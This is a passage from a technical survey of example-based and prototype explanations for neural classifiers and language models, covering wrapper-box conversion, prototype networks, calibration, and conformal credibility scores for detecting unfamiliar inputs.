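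Many of the prototypes would also mean little to someone checking a claim. Ley and Adebayo found that about 35% of them capture pieces of words and about 20% capture grammar, compared with 7% for medical and biological language. This is unsurprising, because a language model has to get endings and prepositions right at every step, but a doubtful medical sentence may trace back mostly to prototypes for sentence structure. The prototypes' names, such as "clinical trial boilerplate", can also be wrong, because a language model wrote them by interpreting each prototype's favoured tokens and nearest snippets. Each explanation covers one token, so a paragraph of 100 tokens has 100 separate explanations. Ley and colleagues list tracing whole sequences and documents among their limitations and future plans.

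*Prototype Transformer* (2026) puts prototypes inside the layers of a language model, where they act as hubs for concepts such as names, dates or illnesses. These prototypes help describe what the model represents, whereas PRISM's divide up the output.

To find out whether a training passage affected an output, the developers would have to retrain the model without that passage or estimate the result. Ley and colleagues have since added such an estimate, which applies influence functions to the prototypes instead of to all the model's parameters. This calculation is separate from the snippet lookup, and the two may pick out different passages.

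## Converting a model that is already trained

Training a prototype network takes computing power and requires the builder to balance several loss terms. A builder who already has a good classifier and can't retrain it can keep the encoder and replace only the classification head. Su and colleagues tested this on language models and call the result a wrapper box.

### Building a wrapper box

The builder needs the labelled training data and access to the network's internal activations. The conversion has four steps:

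1. Run every training example through the trained network once and save the output of the penultimate layer, which comes just before the head. For text, this layer returns a list of numbers for each token, and the average of these lists serves as the embedding.
2. Fit a simple classifier to the saved embeddings and their labels.
3. Embed each new input with the same encoder and pass it to the new classifier instead of the old head.
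4. Keep the training examples, so that the system can show the ones behind each prediction.

Su and colleagues tried three simple classifiers.

| New classifier | How it predicts | Training examples behind a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Majority label of the five closest examples | Those five |
| Decision tree | A few yes/no tests on the embedding lead to a leaf, and the leaf's majority label wins | All examples in that leaf, at least 20 |
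| k-means | Majority label of the cluster with the nearest centre | All examples in that cluster |

The neighbours are the easiest to use as an explanation because the complete list is short, and k-means clusters are the hardest. On ToxiGen, a set of short machine-written statements that people rated as toxic or benign, k-means divided the training data into one cluster of 5,180 statements, nearly all benign, and one of 1,800, mostly toxic. Every input classified as benign therefore has the same 5,180 statements as its complete explanation. With a tree, the examples in the leaf explain only the final vote, because the whole training set helped determine the tests that led to that leaf.

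On ToxiGen, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original network's across three language models and all three classifiers. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the change ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.2. These good results are plausible because the original head was linear, so training had already moved the classes to different sides of a boundary.

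However, overall accuracy can hide a change in the kinds of errors a model makes. With the DeBERTa language model, the tree's accuracy on ToxiGen was only 0.2 points lower than the original model's, but the share of toxic statements caught fell from 74% to 62%. A builder should compare each class's error rate before and after conversion.

Su and colleagues also converted larger language models not fine-tuned for these tasks. Fitting the simple classifiers directly to the embeddings sometimes worked badly, so they first fitted a logistic regression and used its output scores as the new embedding. This weakens the explanation because, on a two-class task, the scores amount to a single number per text, and the nearest neighbours are texts with similar scores, even if they are about different things.

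### Choosing the layer and checking the encoder

The penultimate layer isn't always the best one for finding neighbours. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) fitted a nearest-neighbour classifier to the output of each of the 20 convolutional layers of an image classifier. The choice of layer affected accuracy far more than the number of neighbours did. Middle layers did best on images of handwritten digits and clothing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, layers 16 and 19 matched the original network, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. Neighbours from the first layers mostly shared the input's colours and textures, while those from the last layers sometimes had little in common with it except the class. A builder should try several layers on held-out data and look at the neighbours as well as the accuracy.

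The loss of accuracy also depends on how the encoder was trained. *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared nearest neighbours with a linear head on the same frozen embeddings of ImageNet photographs. With a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, nearest neighbours were right 72.7% of the time and the linear head 76.0%. With a vision transformer trained with labels, nearest neighbours did better, at 77.3% against 75.7%. With encoders trained without labels, nearest neighbours were always four to six points worse than the linear head.

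### The explanation belongs to the new classifier

A wrapper box can disagree with the original network, and the three new classifiers can disagree with one another too. One ToxiGen statement opposed government services for people who cannot help themselves. The tree and k-means classified it as toxic, as the human raters had. The nearest-neighbour vote classified it as benign, although the single closest training statement was labelled toxic. (A short list can thus contradict the prediction, a problem for anyone deciding how many examples to show.)

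Two classifiers with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. On ToxiGen, the DeBERTa network was right 82.8% of the time and its nearest-neighbour wrapper 83.7%. With those accuracies, the two could disagree on as few as about 1% of statements, if they made nearly the same errors, or as many as a third, if their errors never overlapped. The builder has to count the disagreements directly. The system must also return the wrapper's label, because the neighbours don't explain a decision made by the network's original classification head.

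Some builders have to keep the original predictions, for example because a regulator approved that model. Borycki (2025), in *EPIC*, offers prototype explanations for a trained image classifier without changing its architecture. A later method by Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, shows how one can reorganise a network's features without affecting its output. It multiplies the features $z$ by a matrix $U$ that only rotates or reflects them, and builds the reverse operation into the head's weights $W$:

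$$(WU^\top)(Uz) = Wz$$

Rotating the features leaves the scores unchanged, but each rotated feature can represent a more distinct visual concept. Each feature's contribution to the score is exact, while the pictures shown with it are only illustrations. In ProDG, an image generator produces these pictures, so they aren't training examples.

### Which examples would have to go?

Someone who wants to contest a decision may ask which training examples it depends on. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, made this question precise by looking for the smallest set of training examples whose removal before training would have changed the decision. In one case, their classifier had marked a favourable film review as negative, but would have marked it as positive if one negative review had been removed from the training data. Both reviews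 mentioned sex and drugs but had little else in common, which is a reason to overturn the prediction.

The five-example case from the DWAC shows what such a set looks like.

| Removed | Weight for A | Weight for B | P(A) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.404 | 0.503 | 0.736 | A |
| A1 | 0.625 | 0.503 | 0.554 | A |
| A1 and A2 | 0.018 | 0.503 | 0.035 | B |

No other pair changes the label, so A1 and A2 are the smallest set. If the classifier took an equal vote among the three nearest examples, removing A1 alone would be enough, because the three nearest would then be A2, B1 and B2. The smallest set depends on the classifier as well as the data.

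Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of each removal with influence functions and add examples to the removal set until the estimated prediction crosses the decision threshold. A slower version repeats the estimate to find a smaller set. Su and colleagues search among the examples that the wrapper box used. For nearest neighbours, they delete the closest example with the predicted label and repeat until the majority label changes. For trees and k-means, they delete examples in batches and refit the classifier each time.

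They compared the methods on DeBERTa embeddings. In the table, coverage is the share of test inputs for which a method proposed a set, and correctness is the share for which removing that set and refitting the classifier changed the decision. The median size includes only sets whose removal changed the decision.

| Method | ToxiGen: coverage | Correctness | Median size | e-SNLI: coverage | Correctness | Median size |
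|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, fast | 27% | 27% | 51 | 90% | 0.4% | 76,447 |
| Influence functions, slow | 27% | 26% | 33 | 90% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 12% | 24 | 3% | 3% | 89 |
| k-means | 100% | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 100% | 140,523 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 211 | 100% | 100% | 78 |

The size of the set matters more than the perfect scores, because deleting enough examples of one label must eventually change a majority vote. For k-means on ToxiGen, the set was 91% of the training data, which is useless for contesting a decision. For nearest neighbours, it was 211 statements, still too many to dispute one by one. That size also reflects how tightly the encoder had packed the classes, since a typical statement had more than 200 training statements with the predicted label closer to it than the third-closest statement with the other label.

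The comparison with influence functions is also somewhat unfair. Yang and colleagues designed their method for two classes, and e-SNLI has three. Su and colleagues suspect that the uneven class sizes caused the low coverage on ToxiGen. On the five tasks Yang and colleagues used, with embeddings from the language model BERT, the slower version of their method found a set that worked for between 8% and 72% of test inputs. Nearest neighbours are clearly faster, taking less than a second per input to find a set on e-SNLI, compared with 3 to 15 minutes for influence functions.

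**The encoder was not retrained.** Su and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on all the training examples and removed examples only from the classifier on top. Their result therefore doesn't show that the system would have decided differently if it had never seen the removed examples, because retraining the encoder without them would move the embeddings. In the five-example case, suppose that training without A1 moved A2 from a squared distance of 0.5 to 1.5 and left the others in place. A2's weight would fall to 0.22, and removing A1 alone would change the label to B. In other cases, retraining might restore the original label.

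Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using BERT without fine-tuning it on the task. Refitting the logistic regression therefore removed everything the system had learned from the deleted labels. A builder who expects people to contest decisions could do the same and accept some loss of accuracy.

### KMEx: several prototypes for each class

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) converts image classifiers with a method called KMEx. KMEx runs k-means separately on the training embeddings of each class, so every cluster centre has a definite label. The centres serve as prototypes, typically five per class, and a new input gets the label of the nearest one.

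On seven image datasets, KMEx was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network and had no unused prototypes. By contrast, in a version of ProtoPNet trained on handwritten digits, 61% of the prototypes were not the nearest prototype to any training image. Users who looked through those prototypes would get a false idea of what the classifier relies on.

KMEx shows the training images closest to each centre, so it lacks the guarantee that ProtoPNet gets from its projection. A builder could replace each centre with the embedding of the nearest training image, as in the closest-cluster option of the Nadaraya-Watson head, and measure how much accuracy falls.

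Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, explain why the original linear head's weights, one list per class, make poor prototypes. The weights point in a direction that separates the class from the others, which can be far from the direction of the class's embeddings. Suppose that the embeddings of class A are near (1, 3) and those of class B near (−1, 3). The weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) separate the classes perfectly, yet the cosine similarity between (1, 0) and (1, 3) is only 0.32. On photographs of 200 bird species, the average similarity between a class's weights and its embeddings was 0.51, compared with 0.93 for a single k-means centre.

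On the same birds, the network was right 79.1% of the time, KMEx 78.6% and a ProtoPNet trained for the purpose 66.4%. How far ProtoPNet falls behind depends heavily on the set-up. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, ProtoPNet was 13.4 percentage points behind the original network in this study but only 3.7 points behind in the study by Gautam and colleagues, which used prototypes for whole images.

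A converted model can also compare parts of images, but it loses more accuracy. When Boubekki and Clemmensen matched each region of the encoder's final output to a prototype and took a vote across regions, accuracy on the birds was 75.2%. Adding more detailed features from earlier layers reduced it to 52.8%. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the encoder frozen but trains a new linear layer on top of the part prototypes. It reached 82.5% with a ResNet-50, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary version of that model.

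### A student network that learns from the old one

If the encoder can't be reused, the old model can help train a new one. In *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020) train a prototype-based "student" to imitate an ordinary "teacher" network. This is retraining rather than conversion, but it needs only the teacher's class probabilities, not its internal activations.

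The student's prototypes are real training images, 10 or 20 per class. In the simplest version, the student computes the cosine similarity between the input's embedding and each prototype's, replaces negative values with zero, and adds up the results with learned weights. Its loss has four parts:

- The first is the usual loss for predicting the correct label.
- The second penalises differences from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a photograph 0.70 for "classroom" and 0.25 for "conference room", the student also learns that the picture resembles both.
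- The third teaches the student how important each prototype is, by penalising it when masking the least important ones changes its prediction.
- The fourth pulls images towards prototypes of their own class and away from the others.

After each epoch, the system replaces the least important 30% of the prototypes with random training images of the same classes. It computes the prototypes' embeddings from the images, so they still exactly match real examples when the encoder changes. No projection is necessary.

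| Accuracy on | Teacher | Student, simplest version | Student with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of scene | 80.1% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| Tissue images with or without a tumour | 80.5% | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| 50 car models | 70.0% | 72.1% | 60.6% |

The version with attention gives more weight to the image regions that match a prototype. It has more parameters and overfitted on the cars, so the simplest version is the safer starting point. The gains over the teacher may come partly from the extra training signal rather than the prototypes.

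### When to convert and when to train

*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) compares the options in a small experiment on classifying land use from satellite images. A prototype network with a frozen, already trained encoder was right 87.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.7% when the encoder could adapt to the prototypes, and to 92.6% when both learned together from the start. Most of the loss therefore came from freezing the encoder rather than from starting with a trained one.

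If a trained model already exists, it makes sense to convert it first, since this takes one pass through the training data and a quick fit. If the new classifier's error rates are acceptable for every class and the training examples it points to look sensible, there is little reason to retrain. Otherwise, the next step is to train the encoder further with the new head attached. Training from scratch makes sense when no suitable encoder exists, or when the explanation has to compare parts of an input and doing this with a frozen encoder loses too much accuracy.

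## Accuracy, calibration and behaviour on unfamiliar data

An encoder trained through a weighted average usually loses less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with the same encoder trained with a softmax. Prototype networks tend to lose more, and their results vary widely between studies. All these figures come from test data that resemble the training data. A classifier can give a class a high probability even when the input is unlike any of its training examples, so a builder needs a separate measure to detect such inputs.

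### Weighted averages compared with a softmax

Card and colleagues trained a DWAC and a softmax model of the same size on nine datasets and averaged the results over five runs. To measure calibration, they grouped the predictions by stated probability and compared each group's average probability with the share of its predictions that were right. If a group's average probability is 90% but only 87% of its predictions are right, that group is off by three percentage points.

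| Dataset | Accuracy: softmax | Accuracy: DWAC | Calibration error: softmax | Calibration error: DWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (table) | 85.1% | 85.0% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Covertype (table) | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lending Club (table) | 95.6% | 95.5% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 92.8% | 92.7% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 89.8% | 89.7% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Subjectivity (text) | 94.8% | 94.6% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
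| Stack Overflow (text) | 86.9% | 86.6% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| IMDB (text) | 90.5% | 90.4% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Amazon (text) | 74.0% | 73.8% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The DWAC was slightly less accurate than the other model on all nine datasets, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the two were equally accurate. Card and colleagues call the models indistinguishable in accuracy except on Covertype, but the DWAC is probably 0.1 to 0.3 points less accurate. That difference is too small to matter for most uses.

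The gap was 1.4 points on Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest at a location from map data such as elevation. The 100 nearest training examples gave the same label as the full average for only 83% of test inputs, the lowest figure of the nine. Many predictions therefore depended on the combined weight of thousands of more distant examples. A minibatch contains too few examples to reproduce this during training, which may explain the gap.

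The Nadaraya-Watson head had more varied results. In *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, Wang and Sabuncu compared it with a softmax on a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The figures below use all training images as the support set.

| Dataset | Error: softmax | Error: Nadaraya-Watson | Calibration error: softmax | Calibration error: Nadaraya-Watson |
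|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 varied classes) | 26.9% | 27.6% | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 bird species | 49.8% | 47.0% | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| 120 dog breeds | 37.4% | 38.1% | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 47.0% | 43.0% | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| 100 aircraft models | 49.4% | 39.9% | 24.6 | 9.2 |

The head did best on small datasets with subtle differences between classes. Wang and Sabuncu suggest that similar classes keep some weight in each other's averages, which holds the probabilities down. They also suggest that a softmax works well for very different classes because a boundary easily separates them. On iNaturalist, with 10,000 species and about 500,000 training photographs, the gap was small. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 43.7% with a softmax and 42.5% with ten cluster centres per species.

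Most of the calibration advantage disappears if the builder corrects the softmax with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out data after training. For example, dividing scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The classes stay in the same order, so the accuracy doesn't change. On the birds, this correction reduced the softmax's calibration error from 20.2 points to 2.7. A Nadaraya-Watson head with one centre per species and the same correction reached 2.5. On the aircraft, the corrected softmax was slightly better, at 4.4 points against 5.2.

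These experiments date from 2019 and 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. A ResNet-18 that gets half the birds wrong is much weaker than the models builders use today. *DINO-QPM* (2026) reports that a linear layer on an unchanged DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs, gets 87.9% of the birds right. A head that prevents many errors on a weak encoder may have few left to prevent on a strong one.

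Direct tests of either design on such encoders are hard to find, but there are tests of plain nearest neighbours. *DisParQ* (2026) includes one on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled object parts. The test used features that ProtoQuant, the prototype method of Janusz and colleagues, had built on DINOv2. Nearest neighbours were right 83.9% of the time and a linear head 85.2%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 88.7% and 89.1%. Jia and colleagues also found only a small difference with a vision transformer trained on labels. A weighted average would probably also come close to a softmax on a modern encoder, but this needs checking on the task in question.

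### Prototype networks on photographs of birds

Most studies of part prototypes use CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species. The fairest way to measure how much prototypes reduce accuracy is to train an ordinary network with the same encoder in the same study. Janusz and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 and found that ProtoQuant was two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

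Comparisons across studies are much less reliable. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured an accuracy of 66.4% for ProtoPNet on these birds. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, give 76.1% with a DenseNet-161, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists 79.2% with a ResNet-50. The accuracy of the same design varies by about 13 points depending on the encoder and the training, far more than the drop that Janusz and colleagues found.

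*Personalized Interpretability* also lists an accuracy of 85.5% for ProtoPool, a network in which species can share prototypes. *DINO-QPM* gives 83.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but the two networks' encoders may have started from different training data, so we can't conclude from the difference that prototypes improve accuracy.

Even with matched encoders, classifiers that explain their predictions by pointing to training examples can be less accurate than ordinary networks in some cases and more accurate in others. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) compares ProtoPNet with ordinary networks by balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

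| Encoder | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.1% | 72.4% | +2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 79.1% | +0.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.0% | 80.5% | −3.5 |

ProtoPNet helped the weakest encoder most and held back the strongest. Three encoders are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is another reason not to rely on comparisons with old networks.

Part of the accuracy loss may come from prototypes that duplicate each other. Lin and Wright show a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten prototypes represent nearly identical wing patterns. Their own network has ten attention heads that each process the picture differently, and every prototype of a species must use a different head. With the same encoder and number of prototypes, this network was right 81.6% of the time, 5.4 percentage points more than ProtoPNet. They don't report the accuracy of an ordinary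 DenseNet-161, so it's unclear how much of the loss remains.

Accuracy can also rise while the explanations get worse. *DisParQ* reports that fine-tuning DINOv2 for ProtoQuant raised the accuracy of a linear head from 85.2% to 89.1%. However, a score for keeping the parts on the object and off the background fell from 82.1 to 61.2, and the overlap with hand-labelled parts fell from 33.7 to 9.3. With PIP-Net, another prototype method, both accuracy and explanations got worse. Its training recipe updates the whole encoder, and the accuracy of a linear head on its features fell from 77.8% to 57.6%. A recipe that works for an older network can evidently damage a strong modern encoder, so it makes sense to try the frozen encoder first.

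### The cost of prototypes in a language model

PRISM puts prototypes in the last step of a language model, and how much this increases the model's loss depends heavily on the training text. A language model's loss is the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In December 2025, Ley and Adebayo reported a loss of 2.837 on held-out text for their largest PRISM model, compared with 2.724 for an ordinary model. Both had about 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens.

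The December losses correspond to perplexities of 17.1 and 15.2. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the loss, and a value of 15 means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 15 equally likely tokens. The July 2026 paper by Ley and colleagues has a better result on the same text, FineWeb, and a worse one on another collection, Nemotron.

| Training text | Tokens used to train PRISM | Perplexity of PRISM | Perplexity of an ordinary model after 10 billion tokens |
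|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, December 2025 | 10 billion | 17.06 | 15.24 |
| FineWeb, July 2026 | 10 billion | 15.96 | 15.24 |
| Nemotron, July 2026 | 10 billion | 17.90 | 15.50 |
| Nemotron, July 2026 | 40 billion | 15.59 | 15.50 |
| Nemotron, July 2026 | 50 billion | 15.26 | 15.50 |

The loss gap between PRISM and the ordinary model on FineWeb has shrunk from 0.113 to 0.046. On Nemotron, however, PRISM needed more than four times as much text to match the ordinary model, which would presumably also have improved with more text. After training on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, PRISM averaged 48.95% accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks, against 48.89% for the ordinary model. After the same amount of Nemotron, it averaged 47.32% against 49.67%.

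The prototypes don't restrict what PRISM can predict, because the residual restores the hidden state exactly. The gap must come from training, where the extra loss terms pull the hidden states towards the prototypes. A builder could weaken these terms to narrow the gap, but the prototypes would be less specific. In small experiments on children's stories, Ley and colleagues found settings that made the prototypes much more specific with little change in the loss, so the trade-off may be small.

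PRISM's prototypes can also be used to raise accuracy without retraining the model. On four benchmarks, a small fitted correction that strengthens or weakens the active prototypes for each answer raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 43.3%. A similar correction built on a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for splitting a model's internal activations into separate features, added only 0.3 points. The gain from PRISM's correction shows that the prototypes contain information useful for these tasks. The ordinary model scored 40.4% but had no such correction, so the comparison doesn't show that PRISM is the more accurate model.

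The extra computation is small. The largest model's 16,384 prototypes add 26 million parameters, or 1.7%. Training ran at 97.3% of the ordinary model's speed, and peak memory rose from 49.1 to 50.9 gigabytes. In the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, the same number of prototypes adds 10%.

### Memory and speed

The memory needed by a classifier that averages over stored examples grows with the number of examples and the length of the embedding. The table gives the memory for iNaturalist with embeddings of 128 numbers, at four bytes each.

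| What the head stores | Number of embeddings or weight lists | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax weights, one list per species | 10,000 | 5 MB |
| One cluster centre per species | 10,000 | 5 MB |
| Ten cluster centres per species | 100,000 | 51 MB |
| Every training photograph | 500,000 | 256 MB |

Even the full set fits easily on a phone, although the photographs the user will look at take up far more space. Halving the embedding length would halve every figure in the last column.

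Comparing an input with the stored examples also takes little computation. With 500,000 embeddings of 128 numbers each, it takes 64 million multiplications, while a ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion to produce the input's embedding. Wang and Sabuncu found that prediction time almost doubled with a full support set of about 6,000 bird photographs. Comparing an input with that many embeddings takes less than a million multiplications, so most of the delay probably came from how their code handled the data, and a developer may be able to avoid it.

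If the search becomes slow, the system can look at only part of the data. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* describes a version that arranges the examples in a search tree and averages over the $k$ nearest. Prediction time then grows with $k + \log n$ rather than with $n$, the number of examples. Search trees work best when each input has few numbers, so a long embedding may need another method. Averaging over only $k$ examples can also give a different label from the full average, as it would for many inputs in Covertype.

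The number of classes affects training more than prediction. A DWAC with hundreds of classes needs large minibatches, which take more memory. The final layer of a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class grows with the square of the number of classes. This layer has 400,000 weights for 200 species and would have a billion for 10,000. Sharing prototypes among classes, as ProtoPool does, avoids this growth.

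### Why a high probability can be misleading

In the five-example DWAC case, the new input had a probability of 0.736 for class A. Suppose the input moves 3 units at right angles to all the data. By Pythagoras, every squared distance increases by 9, so every weight shrinks by the same factor, $e^{-9}$, or about 0.00012. This factor cancels in the division, so P(A) is still 0.736. But the total weight of class A has fallen from 1.40 to 0.00017, so the prediction now has almost no support in the training data.

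Other movements can increase the probability. Suppose the training set has two examples on a line, one of A at 0 and one of B at 1. The DWAC gives an input at 0 a P(A) of 0.73. If the input moves to −3, away from both examples, P(A) rises to 0.999 because the squared distance to B grows faster than the squared distance to A. With the unsquared distance of the Nadaraya-Watson head, P(A) would stay at 0.73. A softmax behaves like the DWAC here, since its probabilities become more extreme as an input moves away from the boundary.

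Card and colleagues saw this problem when they gave handwritten digits to networks trained on clothing. Both the softmax and the DWAC tended to produce high probabilities. They therefore propose judging an input by the unnormalised weight of a class, which is the sum in the DWAC formula before the division.

### Turning the weight into a credibility score

A raw weight means little by itself because each trained model has its own scale. Conformal prediction, an established statistical framework, solves this by comparing each new input with held-out examples. It needs a measure of nonconformity, a number that is higher when an input fits a label less well. Card and colleagues use the class weight with a minus sign:

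$$\eta(x,k) = -\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} w(h,h_i)$$

The system first computes this number for each of $n$ held-out examples and its true label. For a new input $x$ and a possible label $k$, the conformal p-value is the share of held-out examples that fit their own labels no better than $x$ fits $k$:

$$p(x,k) = \frac{\#\{\,j : \eta(x_j,y_j) \ge \eta(x,k)\,\}}{n}$$

An input's credibility is the largest p-value of any label. The prediction's confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, so it measures how firmly the system can rule out the other labels.

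Suppose ten held-out examples have class weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.1. The original input's weight for A is 1.404, and five of the held-out weights are no higher than that, so the p-value of A is 0.5. The input's weight for B is 0.503, and only one held-out weight is no higher than that, so the p-value of B is 0.1.

| | P(A) | p-value of A | p-value of B | Credibility | Confidence |
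|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.736 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Input moved 3 units away | 0.736 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why an interface should never display confidence alone. The moved input has a confidence of 1 because the system can completely rule out B, even though it can also completely rule out A.

The system can also use the p-values to return a set of labels instead of a single one. The user picks an error rate $\varepsilon$, and the set contains every label with a p-value above $\varepsilon$. For the original input, the set is {A} at an error rate of 20% and {A, B} at 5%. For the moved input, the set is empty at any error rate, so the user can see that no label fits.

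On Fashion-MNIST, Card and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 20%, and the share of sets without the true label stayed close to $\varepsilon$ without exceeding it. Their measure, based on the class weight, produced slightly more sets with several labels and slightly more empty sets than a measure based on the predicted probability, so it is a little less useful on familiar data.

Its advantage is clearer on unfamiliar data. For the handwritten digits, a softmax with the probability-based measure also gave most images low credibility, but the DWAC's scores were closer to zero. The difference was much larger on Covertype, where Card and colleagues left out one of the seven forest types during training and tested the networks on it. The mean credibility of these unfamiliar examples was 0.9 for the softmax and 0.2 for the DWAC. Familiar data have a mean of about 0.5, because their credibility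 is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The missing type therefore looked more typical than most familiar examples by the softmax's score.

The missing type was krummholz, the stunted forest near the tree line. The softmax may have classified it as an extreme case of another mountain forest, well inside that class's decision boundary.

This experiment changed both the head and the measure of nonconformity. The measure probably matters more, since the DWAC's own probabilities were also high on unfamiliar images. A builder could also compute class weights from an ordinary network's embeddings, and it would be useful to know how well that works. You can't tell from a mean of 0.2 what share of examples a given threshold would catch, so anyone who wants to reject unfamiliar inputs would need to measure that share at the threshold they plan to use.

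### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, apply conformal prediction to an ordinary trained network. Their method uses every layer and not just the last one:

1. It saves the output of each layer for every training example.
2. For a new input, it finds the 75 training examples with the most similar output at each layer.
3. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours with a different label, across all layers. This count is the nonconformity.
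4. It compares the counts with those of held-out examples, as above, and predicts the label with the largest p-value.

The method is about as accurate as the original network. It was right 99.1% of the time on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for the network, 90.9% compared with 90.6% on photographs of house numbers, and 93.6% compared with 93.4% on traffic signs. *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) found differences in accuracy of at most 0.4 percentage points on six text tasks.

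The method takes much more memory than a DWAC, because early layers can have tens of thousands of outputs. With 20,000 outputs, a single layer's record of 60,000 images would take up 4.8 gigabytes.

Papernot and McDaniel tested it on images from other datasets and on familiar images turned by 45 degrees.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax probability | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
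| Handwritten digits | Letters from A to J | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

They conclude that credibility is the better guide, but the two columns use different scales. The softmax gave most familiar images a probability above 80%, so 33% is a clear warning, while the credibility of familiar house numbers was spread over the whole range. A fairer test would first convert the softmax probability into a p-value, as Card and colleagues do.

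The count also ignores distance. In the five-example case, moving the input 3 units away leaves its nearest neighbours and their labels unchanged, so its credibility would stay the same. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors can therefore only detect an unfamiliar input if its neighbours disagree within a layer or between layers. This often happens, but an unfamiliar input whose neighbours all share one label would get high credibility. The class weight of a DWAC does account for distance, though it uses only the final embedding.

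The disagreement between layers is useful against deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to change its predicted label. The altered image usually still has neighbours of the right class in the early layers. Papernot and McDaniel report that images altered by existing methods got low credibility, and that attackers who knew about the defence often had to change what the picture visibly showed. To clean up data, they also looked for test images with high credibility for a label that contradicted the dataset, and found that several had a wrong or ambiguous label in the dataset.

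### What the conformal guarantee covers

The user's chosen error rate is mathematically guaranteed if the held-out examples and the new input are exchangeable. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines exchangeable to mean that reordering the data would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

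To prove this, suppose we rank 99 held-out examples and one new input by how badly they fit their true labels. If the 100 were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new input is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 5% chance of being among the worst five. For this to be exact, the p-value formula should also count the new input, which adds 1 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. This hardly matters with thousands of held-out examples.

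A photograph from a different camera or a patient from a different hospital may not be exchangeable with the held-out examples. If so, the argument about ranks fails and no longer limits the error rate. The low credibility of the missing forest type is therefore an experimental result that the theory doesn't guarantee for other data.

The guarantee limits false alarms. If a system rejects every input with a credibility of 5% or less, it will reject at most about 5% of familiar inputs, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs it will accept. The guarantee is also an average over all classes. If a class makes up 5% of the data, the system could miss the true label for every member of that class and still meet an overall error rate of 10%.

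The held-out examples must also play no part in training. Card and colleagues used theirs to decide when to stop training, which slightly favours models that happen to suit those examples. A separate set is safer if the stated error rate matters.

*Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* gives another kind of guarantee, a margin of error for the class probability itself. One part of the margin depends on the kernel's bandwidth and on how quickly the true probabilities can change from one input to the next, which the user has to know or estimate. The other part comes from having a limited number of examples. If the total kernel weight $\kappa$ is above 1, this part is

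$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log\left(\sqrt{1+\kappa}\,/\,\delta\right)}{\kappa}}$$

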